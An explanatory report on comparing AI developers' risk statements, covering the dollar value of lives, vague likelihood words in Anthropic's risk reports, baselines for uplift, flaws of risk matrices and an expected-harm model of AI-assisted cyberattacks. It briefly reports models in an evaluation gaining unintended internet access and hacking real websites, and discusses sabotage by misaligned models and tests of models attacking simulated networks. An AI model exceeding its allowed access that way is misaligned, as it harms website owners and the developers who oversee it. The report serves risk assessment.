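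Existential harm can't be converted to dollars this way. Multiplying $14.2 million by the number of people alive gives about $116 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times the world's yearly economic output. Nobody could pay that much, so the figure no longer measures what people would pay. It also leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

The value of a statistical life can still help in deciding how much to spend on reducing an existential risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per person. In most scenarios in Jones's model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight. But this calculation values the removal of a small risk from each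 living person, which doesn't establish where extinction belongs on a scale that also includes a $1 billion cyberattack.

A scale may leave out some harms. The MIT survey's ten kinds of harm did not include harm to AI systems themselves or to animals. The experts did rate risks to AI welfare, but many found the question hard to fit to the scale, and Saeri and colleagues warn against taking the low ratings to mean that the risk is unimportant.

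### Whether to put a price on lives

Many people object to any exchange rate between deaths and dollars. What people will pay to avoid a risk depends on what they can afford, and accepting a small risk for money is not the same as accepting death for a larger sum. Money and lives are also lost in different ways, and *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* distinguishes between a marginal loss for everyone and a total loss for some. If Californians shared a loss of $1 billion equally, each would lose about $26, whereas 50 deaths take everything from 50 people. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019), a later version of that research, estimates that avoiding major pandemics is worth at least 10% of a year's consumption. It also finds that the value of preventing one kind of catastrophe depends on the risk of others, so a fixed price per death is at best an approximation for very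 large disasters.

Regulators also disagree about the dollar value of a life. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance in 2024 that valued children's lives at twice the adult figure, then returned to a single value in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The Federal Register notice (2026) cites W. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt University, who saw "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach. Anterola and colleagues avoid the problem for biological weapons by measuring harm in casualties, but they measure harm from cyberattacks in dollars.

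The usual reply that a cut-off of "50 deaths or $1 billion" already puts a price on lives is only partly right. California attaches the same legal duties to both, but legislators can choose two warning levels without believing that they are equally bad. The history of the numbers suggests that nobody chose the prices deliberately. An earlier draft of SB 53, analyzed by a committee of the California State Assembly, set the cut-off at 100 people or $1 billion, which implied $10 million per death. The final version halved the number of people, which doubled the implied price. Similarly, the MIT survey's implied price rose tenfold when Saeri and colleagues changed the financial loss figure, and *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* calls its own threshold "somewhat arbitrary".

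The reply is more convincing when someone has to choose between risks. If a company can prevent only one of the two attacks above, and chooses to prevent the one that would do $50 billion of damage, it has valued 2,000 lives at less than $50 billion, whether or not it wrote down a price. Stating the price at least lets other people challenge it.

A reader comparing documents can usually keep deaths and financial losses in separate columns. If a ranking has to combine them, the reader can calculate it with each death valued at $10 million, $20 million and then $100 million. If the order stays the same, the choice among those values doesn't matter. Otherwise, the reader should report the value used alongside the ranking.

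## Converting likelihood statements from one document to another

Severity cut-offs often include numbers, but likelihood statements are mostly phrases, and the phrases refer to different things. "Reliably low", Anthropic's goal for catastrophic risk across the industry, describes a level of likelihood. "Significantly more likely", the standard in its weapons thresholds, describes an increase over some baseline. "Foreseeable and material", from the American laws, is a legal test that a court might have to apply after something has gone wrong.

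A level of likelihood can't be converted into a change in likelihood, or the reverse, without more information. If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack from one in a million to one in 10,000, the attack becomes 100 times more likely, yet many people would still call the risk low. A reader should therefore check whether a phrase describes a level or a change, then look for a number, a unit and a baseline.

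### Anthropic's verdicts in 2026

The verdicts in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, cover four threats:

- sabotage by a misaligned model: "very low but not negligible"
- automated research and development: "very low"
- non-novel chemical or biological weapons: "very low but not negligible"
- novel chemical or biological weapons: "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

Anthropic later raised its rating for misalignment risk. In April, Anthropic (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. On July 24, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5 as very low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that three weeks later the company published its second Risk Report and raised the rating to "low", citing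 recent cybersecurity incidents. For the next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low".

None of these verdicts includes a probability, although Anthropic describes its Risk Reports as quantifying risk. In the February report, one of the few numbers near a verdict is about severity. Anthropic is most worried about sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half. The report doesn't give the starting likelihood or the likelihood of the sabotage.

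"Low" also has two meanings in the February report. It is a rating one step above "very low", but Anthropic also uses it in the summary to describe the risks from all four threats, three of which it rated "very low". The two meanings are easy to confuse. The system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 originally listed the alignment risk as "low", and on June 25 Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" to match a later section of the card. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, says the rating for automated research stayed at "low" in August, but February's table lists it as "very low".

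The August change from "very low" to "low" is also hard to interpret because the two ratings alone don't show whether Anthropic's best estimate rose or its range of plausible estimates widened. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It chose "low" because it had become less certain.

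The August verdict rests on a formula, which the blogger thezvi goes through claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. For each type of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies the probability that it occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic describes these values in words. Severe misalignment that is widespread but undetected is "very unlikely", and its harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If a reader takes those phrases to mean a 1% chance of occurrence and 70% of the harm prevented, 0.3% of the possible harm remains. If a reader takes them to mean 9% and 55%, about 4% remains, more than 13 times as much. Both readings are reasonable, and the differences between them compound because the formula multiplies its terms.

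Vague words also make it hard to tell whether an outside reviewer agrees with a developer. METR reviewed Anthropic's February assessment of sabotage and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting claims weak. But METR could have meant a probability of 1 in 1,000 and Anthropic 1 in 100,000.

METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" verdict on automated research. According to METR, the verdict relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. None of them thought there was a more than 50% chance that, with three months of work on its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The verdict leaves out the probability, time period and defined outcome that were in the survey question.

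### How people interpret words of probability

The CIA analyst Sherman Kent described an early test of likelihood wording in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951, his office had written that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent said he had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance.

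That was an informal poll of one small office. In a later experiment, described by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), 23 NATO officers read a set of sentences that differed only in their probability words. The officers largely agreed on the meaning of "better than even" but disagreed widely on most of the other phrases.

Kent proposed defining the words, so that "probable", for example, would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also defines such words in its reports, using "very likely" for a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" for one below 10%. In a 2009 study, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each conveyed. Answers tended to fall much closer to 50% than the definitions allow. Giving people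 the table of definitions helped little, but printing the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", helped more.

In 2014, Budescu's team published a larger version of the study, covering 24 countries and 17 languages, and found the same pattern. When a sentence contained only words, roughly a quarter of answers matched the panel's definitions. Printing numbers beside the words raised that share to roughly 40%, so most answers still did not match.

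These results are discouraging for anyone comparing AI documents, because the IPCC's readers had definitions to consult, while Anthropic has not published any for "low" and "very low". Adopting the IPCC's definitions would not solve the problem, because its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. Like NIST's lowest level, it would put most of the disasters in company frameworks in a single category. A scale for catastrophes needs most of its levels below 1%, with each perhaps ten times less likely than the one above.

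If a calculation needs a probability that the document doesn't give, a reader can try 0.01% and then 1%, label both as assumptions, and check whether the conclusion changes.

### Per release, per company or per year

A numerical likelihood still needs a unit, such as per release or per year. Suppose ten companies each release five models a year, every company truthfully reports that each new model has a 0.1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* releases contributes to a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance per release.

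| Unit | Number of releases | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per release | 1 | 0.1% |
| Per company per year | 5 | 0.5% |
| Per year for all ten companies | 50 | 4.9% |
| Per decade for all ten companies | 500 | 39% |

All four rows describe the same situation. The same calculation in reverse shows that to keep the yearly risk from all ten companies below 1%, the risk from each release would have to stay below about 0.02%.

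The 4.9% figure assumes that the releases are independent, which is a strong assumption. If all the companies rely on similar safeguards, one trick could defeat all of them, and the releases would tend to fail together. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be lower than 4.9%. In the extreme case where all 50 releases succeed or fail together, it is only 0.1%, but a failure would involve all 50 models. Whatever the correlation, the yearly chance can't exceed 5%, the sum of the 50 separate risks.

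A risk stated "per release" must also specify a period of use. A figure of 0.1% might cover only two months if a successor then replaces each model, but risks accumulate if old models remain available for years.

The unit of a likelihood statement is easy to miss in Anthropic's verdicts. Anthropic writes in February that its Risk Report assesses the company's activities as a whole, whereas a system card covers one or two models. "Very low" in the report therefore covers more models than "very low" in a system card, and neither verdict specifies a period. The February verdict of "very low" on automated research is also meant to hold both for the risk that Anthropic adds to that from other developers and for the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. With ten similar developers and independent risks, the second risk would be about ten times the first.

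The choice of unit affects the impression a number makes. According to thezvi, Anthropic found that in one evaluation its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and that in three incidents they hacked real websites. A rate of about one incident per 47,000 occasions sounds more reassuring than a count of three incidents of hacking real websites.

### Uplift depends on the baseline

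A statement that something became more likely needs a baseline as well as a unit. OpenAI's baseline for weapons is the tools of 2021, and Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for novel weapons. Amazon's 2025 threshold for cyberattacks counts help only when it goes beyond "other publicly available research or tools", so its baseline moves forward whenever someone publishes a better tool. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares Amazon's threshold with those of other companies.

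In the invented example below, a team attempting some harmful task succeeds 10% of the time with a new model.

| Baseline | Success rate without the new model | Increase in percentage points | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools of 2021 | 1% | 9 | 10 |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 2% | 8 | 5 |
| Models available now | 8% | 2 | 1.25 |

If "significant" meant at least a fivefold increase, the model would provide significant uplift under the first two baselines but not under the third. A threshold of three percentage points would give the same result here, but the two thresholds can give different results when the starting rate is very low.

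To convert uplift from one baseline to another, a reader needs to know how much the success rate changed between the two baselines. For example, if the success rate is 1% with 2021 tools, 2% with 2023 models and 10% with a new model, the new model's uplift over the 2021 tools is tenfold when ratios are multiplied (two times five), or nine percentage points when differences are added (one plus eight). The companies' thresholds don't include the change between baselines, so the conversion is a guess.

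A fixed baseline becomes harder to test against as it ages. To measure uplift over a 2021 baseline today, researchers need a comparison group that avoids newer tools, including AI-written answers in ordinary search engines. A moving baseline is easier to test against but can hide accumulated risk. A model's uplift falls to zero once a rival releases an equally capable one, although the model is as dangerous as before.

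Google DeepMind's baseline, a world without generative AI, looks similar to OpenAI's, the tools available in 2021. However, the 2021 tools included early text generators such as GPT-3, while a present-day world without generative AI would have newer laboratory equipment and software. The difference is probably small for most tasks, so comparing these two baselines is safer than comparing either with Amazon's.

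### From a capability threshold to a likelihood

A capability threshold describes what would happen if someone tried to cause harm. Converting it to a likelihood requires at least three more quantities: how many people would try, how often each would try, and how often an attempt would succeed with and without the model.

Suppose a model meets a threshold for helping novices make a known pathogen. Worldwide, 200 people want to carry out an attack with one, and each tries on average once in ten years, which makes 20 attempts a year. The success rate per attempt is 0.1% without the model and 1% with it. If all 200 use the model, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year rises from 2% to 18%.

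With only two attempts a year, the yearly chance would rise from 0.2% to 2%. If safeguards block the model's help in 18 of the original 20 attempts, the yearly chance is 3.7% instead of 18%.

Capability tests don't help estimate the number of attempts, and for biological weapons the historical record offers only a rough guide. Anthropic notes in its February report that terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons, and that casualties have been limited so far. It argues that the expected harm is substantial even if attempts are rare, because one attack could do so much damage. That may well be right, but it is an argument about severity and doesn't show whether "rare" means two attempts a year or 20.

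Some thresholds come closer to a likelihood than others. Jackson and colleagues quote one from Magic, a company that develops AI for writing software. One of its tests is whether a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power would have "a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure". This specifies the actor, the time and the budget, but describes the success rate only as "substantial". To estimate how many attacks would succeed each year, a reader has to assume both a success rate and a number of attempts. If the success rate were 20% and ten such people tried each year, the expected number of successes would be two. More detailed risk models divide an attack into stages and estimate the success rate of each one separately.

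### Whether the frameworks imply too much confidence

Some critics argue that companies leave out numbers because honest estimates would look bad. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers five company frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025. The institute is a nonprofit that considers disaster the most likely result of building superhuman AI. Collman, Rogero and Brewer find that none of the five specifies an acceptable level of remaining risk or a process for estimating probabilities.

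Much of Collman and colleagues' argument concerns wording. For instance, where Google DeepMind described safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm", they would insert "we assess to" before "pose", because a test can miss a capability. A negative result shows only that the testers could not elicit the capability with their methods. Treating it as proof of safety implicitly sets the chance of a missed capability at zero. Leaving out poorly understood threats likewise sets their likelihood at zero. Anthropic's 2025 policy excluded highly persuasive AI from its commitments because the company considered the capability too poorly understood, which is not evidence that the risk is small.

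The main argument against giving precise probabilities is that they would mislead. A figure such as 0.3% can look like a measurement when it is one person's guess, and readers may remember the figure and forget the caveats. Kent met the same resistance from colleagues he called "poets", who thought numbers gave a false impression of exactness. In its February report, Anthropic writes that the probabilities for automated research are "difficult to assess" and that it does not have consensus on a specific one. It sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and sometimes reasons informally. Koessler and colleagues favor risk thresholds in principle, but they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now because risk estimates are too unreliable.

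This is a good argument against single figures but a weak one against ranges. "Between 0.01% and 2% a year, based mainly on judgment" shows more uncertainty than "very low" does, and other people can check it against later evidence or disagree with it. Collman and colleagues welcome such disagreement. They say the framework itself need not contain the numbers and could instead commit the company to a process for producing and updating them. They point to NASA, which often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would halt.

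Numbers would also make it possible to calculate how uncertainty about an argument affects the risk estimate. Suppose a company's safety case implies a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, but there is a 10% chance that it contains a serious mistake, which would make the risk 5%. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%. Most of that comes from the possibility of a mistake, so refining the 0.1% estimate would barely change the total. Anthropic may have reasoned similarly in August, when it raised its rating while still believing that its arguments supported the lower one.

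A likelihood rating can rely on a safeguard that has an undiscovered gap. In February, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers, filters meant to block help with biological weapons, among the safeguards behind its "very low but not negligible" rating for non-novel weapons. It later disclosed that from May 2025 until April 2026 the filters had not run on a large set of conversations with contractors, as The Next Web reported. Anthropic did not know about the gap when it gave the rating, though nobody has shown that the gap led to an attack.

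The criticism is less fair to Anthropic's recent practice than to the older frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all replaced the versions that Collman and colleagues reviewed. Anthropic now assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, describes some of its ratings as uncertain, and has raised one because of that uncertainty. Collman and colleagues also predict that honest estimates would be unacceptably high, but they don't show this. Their narrower complaint still applies, since without a probability or a time period, outsiders can't check whether "low" was right, and a company can't easily check it either.

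## Combining likelihood and severity: a worked translation for cyberattack risk

After converting severity and likelihood, a reader can combine them in a risk matrix or multiply them to get expected harm. The matrix is easier to use because most company documents use words instead of numbers, but it can rank two risks in the wrong order even if every level is accurate.

### Errors in risk matrices

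Suppose a matrix has one likelihood level that ends at 10% and one severity level that covers 101 to 1,000 deaths. An attack with a 9% chance of killing 900 people has an expected harm of 81 deaths. An attack with an 11% chance of killing 101 people has an expected harm of about 11 deaths. Both have the same severity level, but the second is one likelihood level higher, so it lands in the higher cell even though its expected harm is lower.

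The bands of the UK National Risk Register can lead to the same mistake. If deaths are the only serious effect, a 4% chance of 900 deaths scores 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact, while a 6% chance of 250 deaths scores 4 for both. The second risk scores higher even though its expected deaths are lower, at 15 compared with 36.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. In many pairs, both hazards fall in the same cell. In many others, one hazard is more likely and the other more severe, so which risk is greater depends on figures that the matrix does not record.

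Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for risks whose frequency falls as their severity rises, because they can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. The table shows three invented risks in a matrix that divides likelihood at 50% and severity at 500 deaths. A risk below both thresholds rates "low", and a risk above one rates "medium".

| Likelihood | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Matrix rating |
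| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 50 | 35 | Medium |
| 40% | 350 | 140 | Low |
| 5% | 700 | 35 | Medium |

The "low" risk is four times as large as either "medium" one. Ranking the risks at random would be more accurate on average than ranking them by these labels. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's results, notes that this pattern is quite common. Cyberattacks fit it, since phishing is constant but usually causes small losses, while attacks on power grids are rare and cause large ones.

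A matrix also can't be used to add risks together, because it doesn't specify how many "low" risks equal one "medium" risk. This matters for cybercrime, where millions of small attacks can do more damage than a few large ones. Cox adds that the categories can't guide spending on safeguards. A million dollars might halve one "high" risk and barely change another.

A compromise for risks with little historical data is to estimate likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, as *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends. If each band starts at ten times the one below, adding a risk's two band numbers replaces multiplying its likelihood by its severity. Two risks with the same total can still have products that differ by a factor of almost 100. But if their totals differ by two or more, and the bands are correct,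 the totals rank them correctly.

### How an expected-harm model works

Researchers at SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, have done much of the work on expected-harm models for AI. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) say that a risk model should combine a scenario, which lays out the steps from a source of danger to a harm, with an estimate of how likely and how harmful that scenario is. They criticize companies for presenting capability scores as risk estimates, when a score is only one input to a risk model.

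The harm that an AI model adds is the difference between two products:

(attempts × success rate × harm per success, with the model) − (attempts × success rate × harm per success, without it)

Suppose the baseline harm is $10 million a year, from 1,000 attempts with a 2% success rate and $500,000 lost per success. If the model raises attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the total is $22.5 million and the added harm is $12.5 million. The extra attempts alone would add $5 million, and so would the higher success rate alone. The remaining $2.5 million comes from the higher success rate applying to the extra attempts.

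The success rate of an attack with several stages is the product of the chances of getting through each stage, given success in the earlier ones. Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI estimated these chances for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Their figures include 60% for getting into the network, 65% for moving through it and 85% for getting data out. Multiplying the chances for all seven uncertain stages gives an 8.4% chance of completing the attack.

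Sometimes an attacker needs only one of several routes to work. If phishing gets an attacker into a network 30% of the time, exploiting a software flaw works 20% of the time, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%.

### The companies' cyber thresholds

Anterola and colleagues used this approach in July 2026 to translate the cyber thresholds of the three largest developers into dollars per year. They started from very different wording:

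- OpenAI, High: the model removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws.
- OpenAI, Critical: the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal.
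- Google DeepMind: the model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale.
- Anthropic: none. Its policy once listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk and left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, but Jackson and colleagues note that the company's separate Frontier Compliance Framework contains risk tiers for cyberattacks.

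Because OpenAI's Critical threshold has no counterpart at the other two companies, Anterola and colleagues estimated the yearly harm from a model that can carry out attacks of this kind, rather than the harm implied by each company's threshold wording. They then asked how much access the public could have before the harm became too great.

### From $500 billion to $67.9 billion

The baseline is an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate includes direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks, and spending on defense, but not stolen intellectual property or damage to reputations.

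Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For each, they estimated how many extra attempts a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would cause if the public had access to it, and how many of those would succeed. Five of the ten appear below.

| Kind of attack | Attempts a year at baseline | Harm per success | Baseline harm | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm |
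| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | $10,000 | $80 billion | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | $250,000 | $85 billion | 15% | 20% | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | $4 million | $100 billion | 10% | 60% | $12 billion |
| Attacks on hardened organizations through unknown flaws | 2,500 | $50 million | $25 billion | 5% | 1% | $0.06 billion |
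| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | $3 billion | $18 billion | 2% | 0.2% | $0.01 billion |
| All ten kinds | | | $500 billion | | | $67.9 billion |

In the first row, 20% of 80 million is 16 million extra attempts. If 12% succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion. The success rates in the last two rows are low because Anterola and colleagues expect AI to draw less skilled attackers toward difficult targets, where most would fail.

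They then multiplied the total by an exposure figure for each release condition. The multipliers below are averages across the ten kinds of attack.

| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | About 0.58 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | About 0.005 | $0.32 billion |
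| Internal use | Close to 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

To find how much exposure is tolerable, Anterola and colleagues divided California's figure of $1 billion by the $67.9 billion of exposure that comes with public access. The result is about 1.5%, so safeguards would have to remove 98.5% of that exposure. The tolerable share depends on the baseline cost of cybercrime. It is about 7% at $100 billion a year and 0.7% at $1 trillion.

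Published safeguard figures aren't yet enough to determine whether a company meets such a target. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If refusals were the only safeguard and every attacker tried once, 8.5% of the exposure would remain, nearly six times the target. The true exposure could be higher because real attackers try repeatedly, or lower because OpenAI also monitors accounts and sets stricter limits for users it considers high-risk.

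Restricting access may also delay the harm rather than prevent it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading models with downloadable weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI warned that this gap might not predict how soon downloadable models would match the latest jump in capability.

### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

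Anterola and colleagues use two models from April 2026 to illustrate the effect of different thresholds. AISI had tested both on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the attack would take a person about 20 hours.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 runs. OpenAI rated the model High, added safeguards and launched a trusted-access program. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, but it triggered no cyber safeguards under Anthropic's policy because the policy had no cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the formal response was weaker for the more capable model.

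Comparing 6 with 2 is misleading, however, because the scores come from different months. In April, Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 completed 2. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed 6, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, and GPT-5.5 completed 3, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

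Ten runs are too few to separate scores like these. A result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and 6 out of 10 with a rate from 26% to 88%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI considered the two models similarly capable. The case is still a good example of similar models getting different formal ratings, but it is weak evidence that the more dangerous model went unrated.

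Anthropic also held Mythos Preview back from general release because it considered the model too powerful, although no threshold required this. It announced the model alongside a cybersecurity initiative called Project Glasswing. If this release counts as vetted access, the model by Anterola and colleagues gives an added harm of about $0.3 billion a year. With the same inputs, it gives about $33 billion a year for GPT-5.5, which is available to the public with safety filters.

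Anthropic, whose policy has no cyber threshold, thus chose a release condition with roughly a hundredth of the estimated harm. A reader who compared only formal ratings would have concluded the opposite. But the restriction was voluntary, and Anthropic could have widened access without crossing a cyber threshold.

### The tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

SecurityWeek describes some of the evidence behind OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra: the model got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, found two previously unknown flaws by itself, and combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. In August, while testing was under way, OpenAI offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of an earlier model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

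An outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was slightly less alarming. It concludes that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities Irregular observed did not include successfully attacking fully hardened targets. The model scored 52% on evading detection, nearly the same as GPT-5.6 Sol (51%), which OpenAI had rated only High.

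AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports the UK institute's next and much stronger result, on a harder simulated network with better security and no deliberately planted way in. The table compares its results with the earlier ones, using run counts for the Astra models from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

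| Month in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Runs in which it completed the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
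| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Twelve runs are enough to be informative here, since 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 74% on this network, even allowing for chance. The result also clearly separates OpenAI's two levels, because the High model failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

AISI's test result doesn't give the success rate of attacks by the public, because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by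 telling organizations to reassess their resilience.

These results show how quickly the July model's inputs have aged. The model uses test scores in only two of its ten rows, ransomware and data theft against large companies. Raising the success rate in both from 60% to 100% increases the total from $67.9 billion to $79.9 billion, less than a fifth.

Zero Energy is more like the row for hardened organizations, where Anterola and colleagues assumed 125 extra attempts a year and a 1% success rate. With a 50% success rate, the added harm in that row would rise from $0.06 billion to about $3 billion. If the number of extra attempts also rose to 2,500 a year, the added harm would be $62.5 billion. At $50 a run, many more attempts are plausible, but a simulation can't show how many criminals would make them.

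### How far to trust the estimate

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their inputs are weak. They chose the numbers for the ten kinds of attack so that the baseline would total $500 billion, and they also used their own judgment to set the extra attempts and the release multipliers. The one result they consider firm is that public access adds more than $1 billion a year at any baseline between $100 billion and $1 trillion.

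Even that result is weak evidence of how dangerous a particular model is. If a model never completes The Last Ones, the estimate is still $49.9 billion, because phishing, email fraud and other common attacks don't depend on the test score. The $1 billion benchmark is also only 0.2% of the $500 billion baseline, so any widely available tool that increased cybercrime by more than 0.2% would exceed it.

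The success rate in the ransomware row is doubtful too. It comes from The Last Ones, a test with no active defenders that starts after the attacker has gained access to the network. Multiplying the stage-by-stage estimates gives 8.4% instead of 60%, and Anterola and colleagues leave the sevenfold difference unresolved. Using 8.4% in both rows that depend on the test would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

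Other choices lower the estimate. The calculation applies the new success rates only to extra attempts, which assumes that existing criminals gain nothing from the model. If they also reached the new rates for phishing, fraud, ransomware and data theft, the added harm would be about $164 billion, more than twice the published figure. It also assumes that the number of people involved still limits attackers, although a model working by itself could launch attacks much faster.

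Models can also reduce harm by finding flaws for companies to fix and by filtering out phishing messages, but Anterola and colleagues set these defensive benefits to zero. If defensive AI prevented half of the added harm from the four most common kinds of attack, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If it prevented all of that added harm, the total would fall to $18.25 billion. These reductions are hypothetical too, since nobody has measured the defensive benefit on the same scale.

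The kinds of attack also overlap. Criminals use stolen passwords to launch ransomware attacks, so adding up the rows may count some harm twice. Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. They can represent such connections, and researchers can update them as evidence arrives.

The most serious mismatch is that this total covers a year, while California's figure applies to a single incident. A closer comparison uses only the two rows where average harm exceeds $1 billion per success, which are disruption of critical infrastructure and attacks on a whole country. The model adds about 0.0026 successes a year across those two rows, or one roughly every 380 years.

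On the same inputs, public access adds expected yearly harm of 68 times California's $1 billion figure, but only about a 0.3% chance per year of an incident that exceeds that figure. The second estimate uses the law's unit, a single incident, but it is sensitive to how much damage varies between attacks. Attacks through software suppliers average $500 million each, and some would do far more damage than that. If one in ten exceeded $1 billion, the expected number of such incidents would rise from 0.0026 to about 0.04 a year.

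Writing the inputs down at least allows this kind of check, which a rating of "High" alone does not. For example, the baseline implies about seven successful attacks a year that each cause at least $3 billion of harm on average. That seems high for events that would be hard to hide, and anyone with good incident records could test it.

### Why the method gives no number for biological weapons

The formula applies to any kind of misuse, but Anterola and colleagues could not fill in any of its three terms for biological weapons. Police reports and surveys record millions of cybercrimes, but there are almost no modern records of sophisticated biological attacks. The number of attempts is close to zero, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can estimate these values but cannot check them against past attacks.

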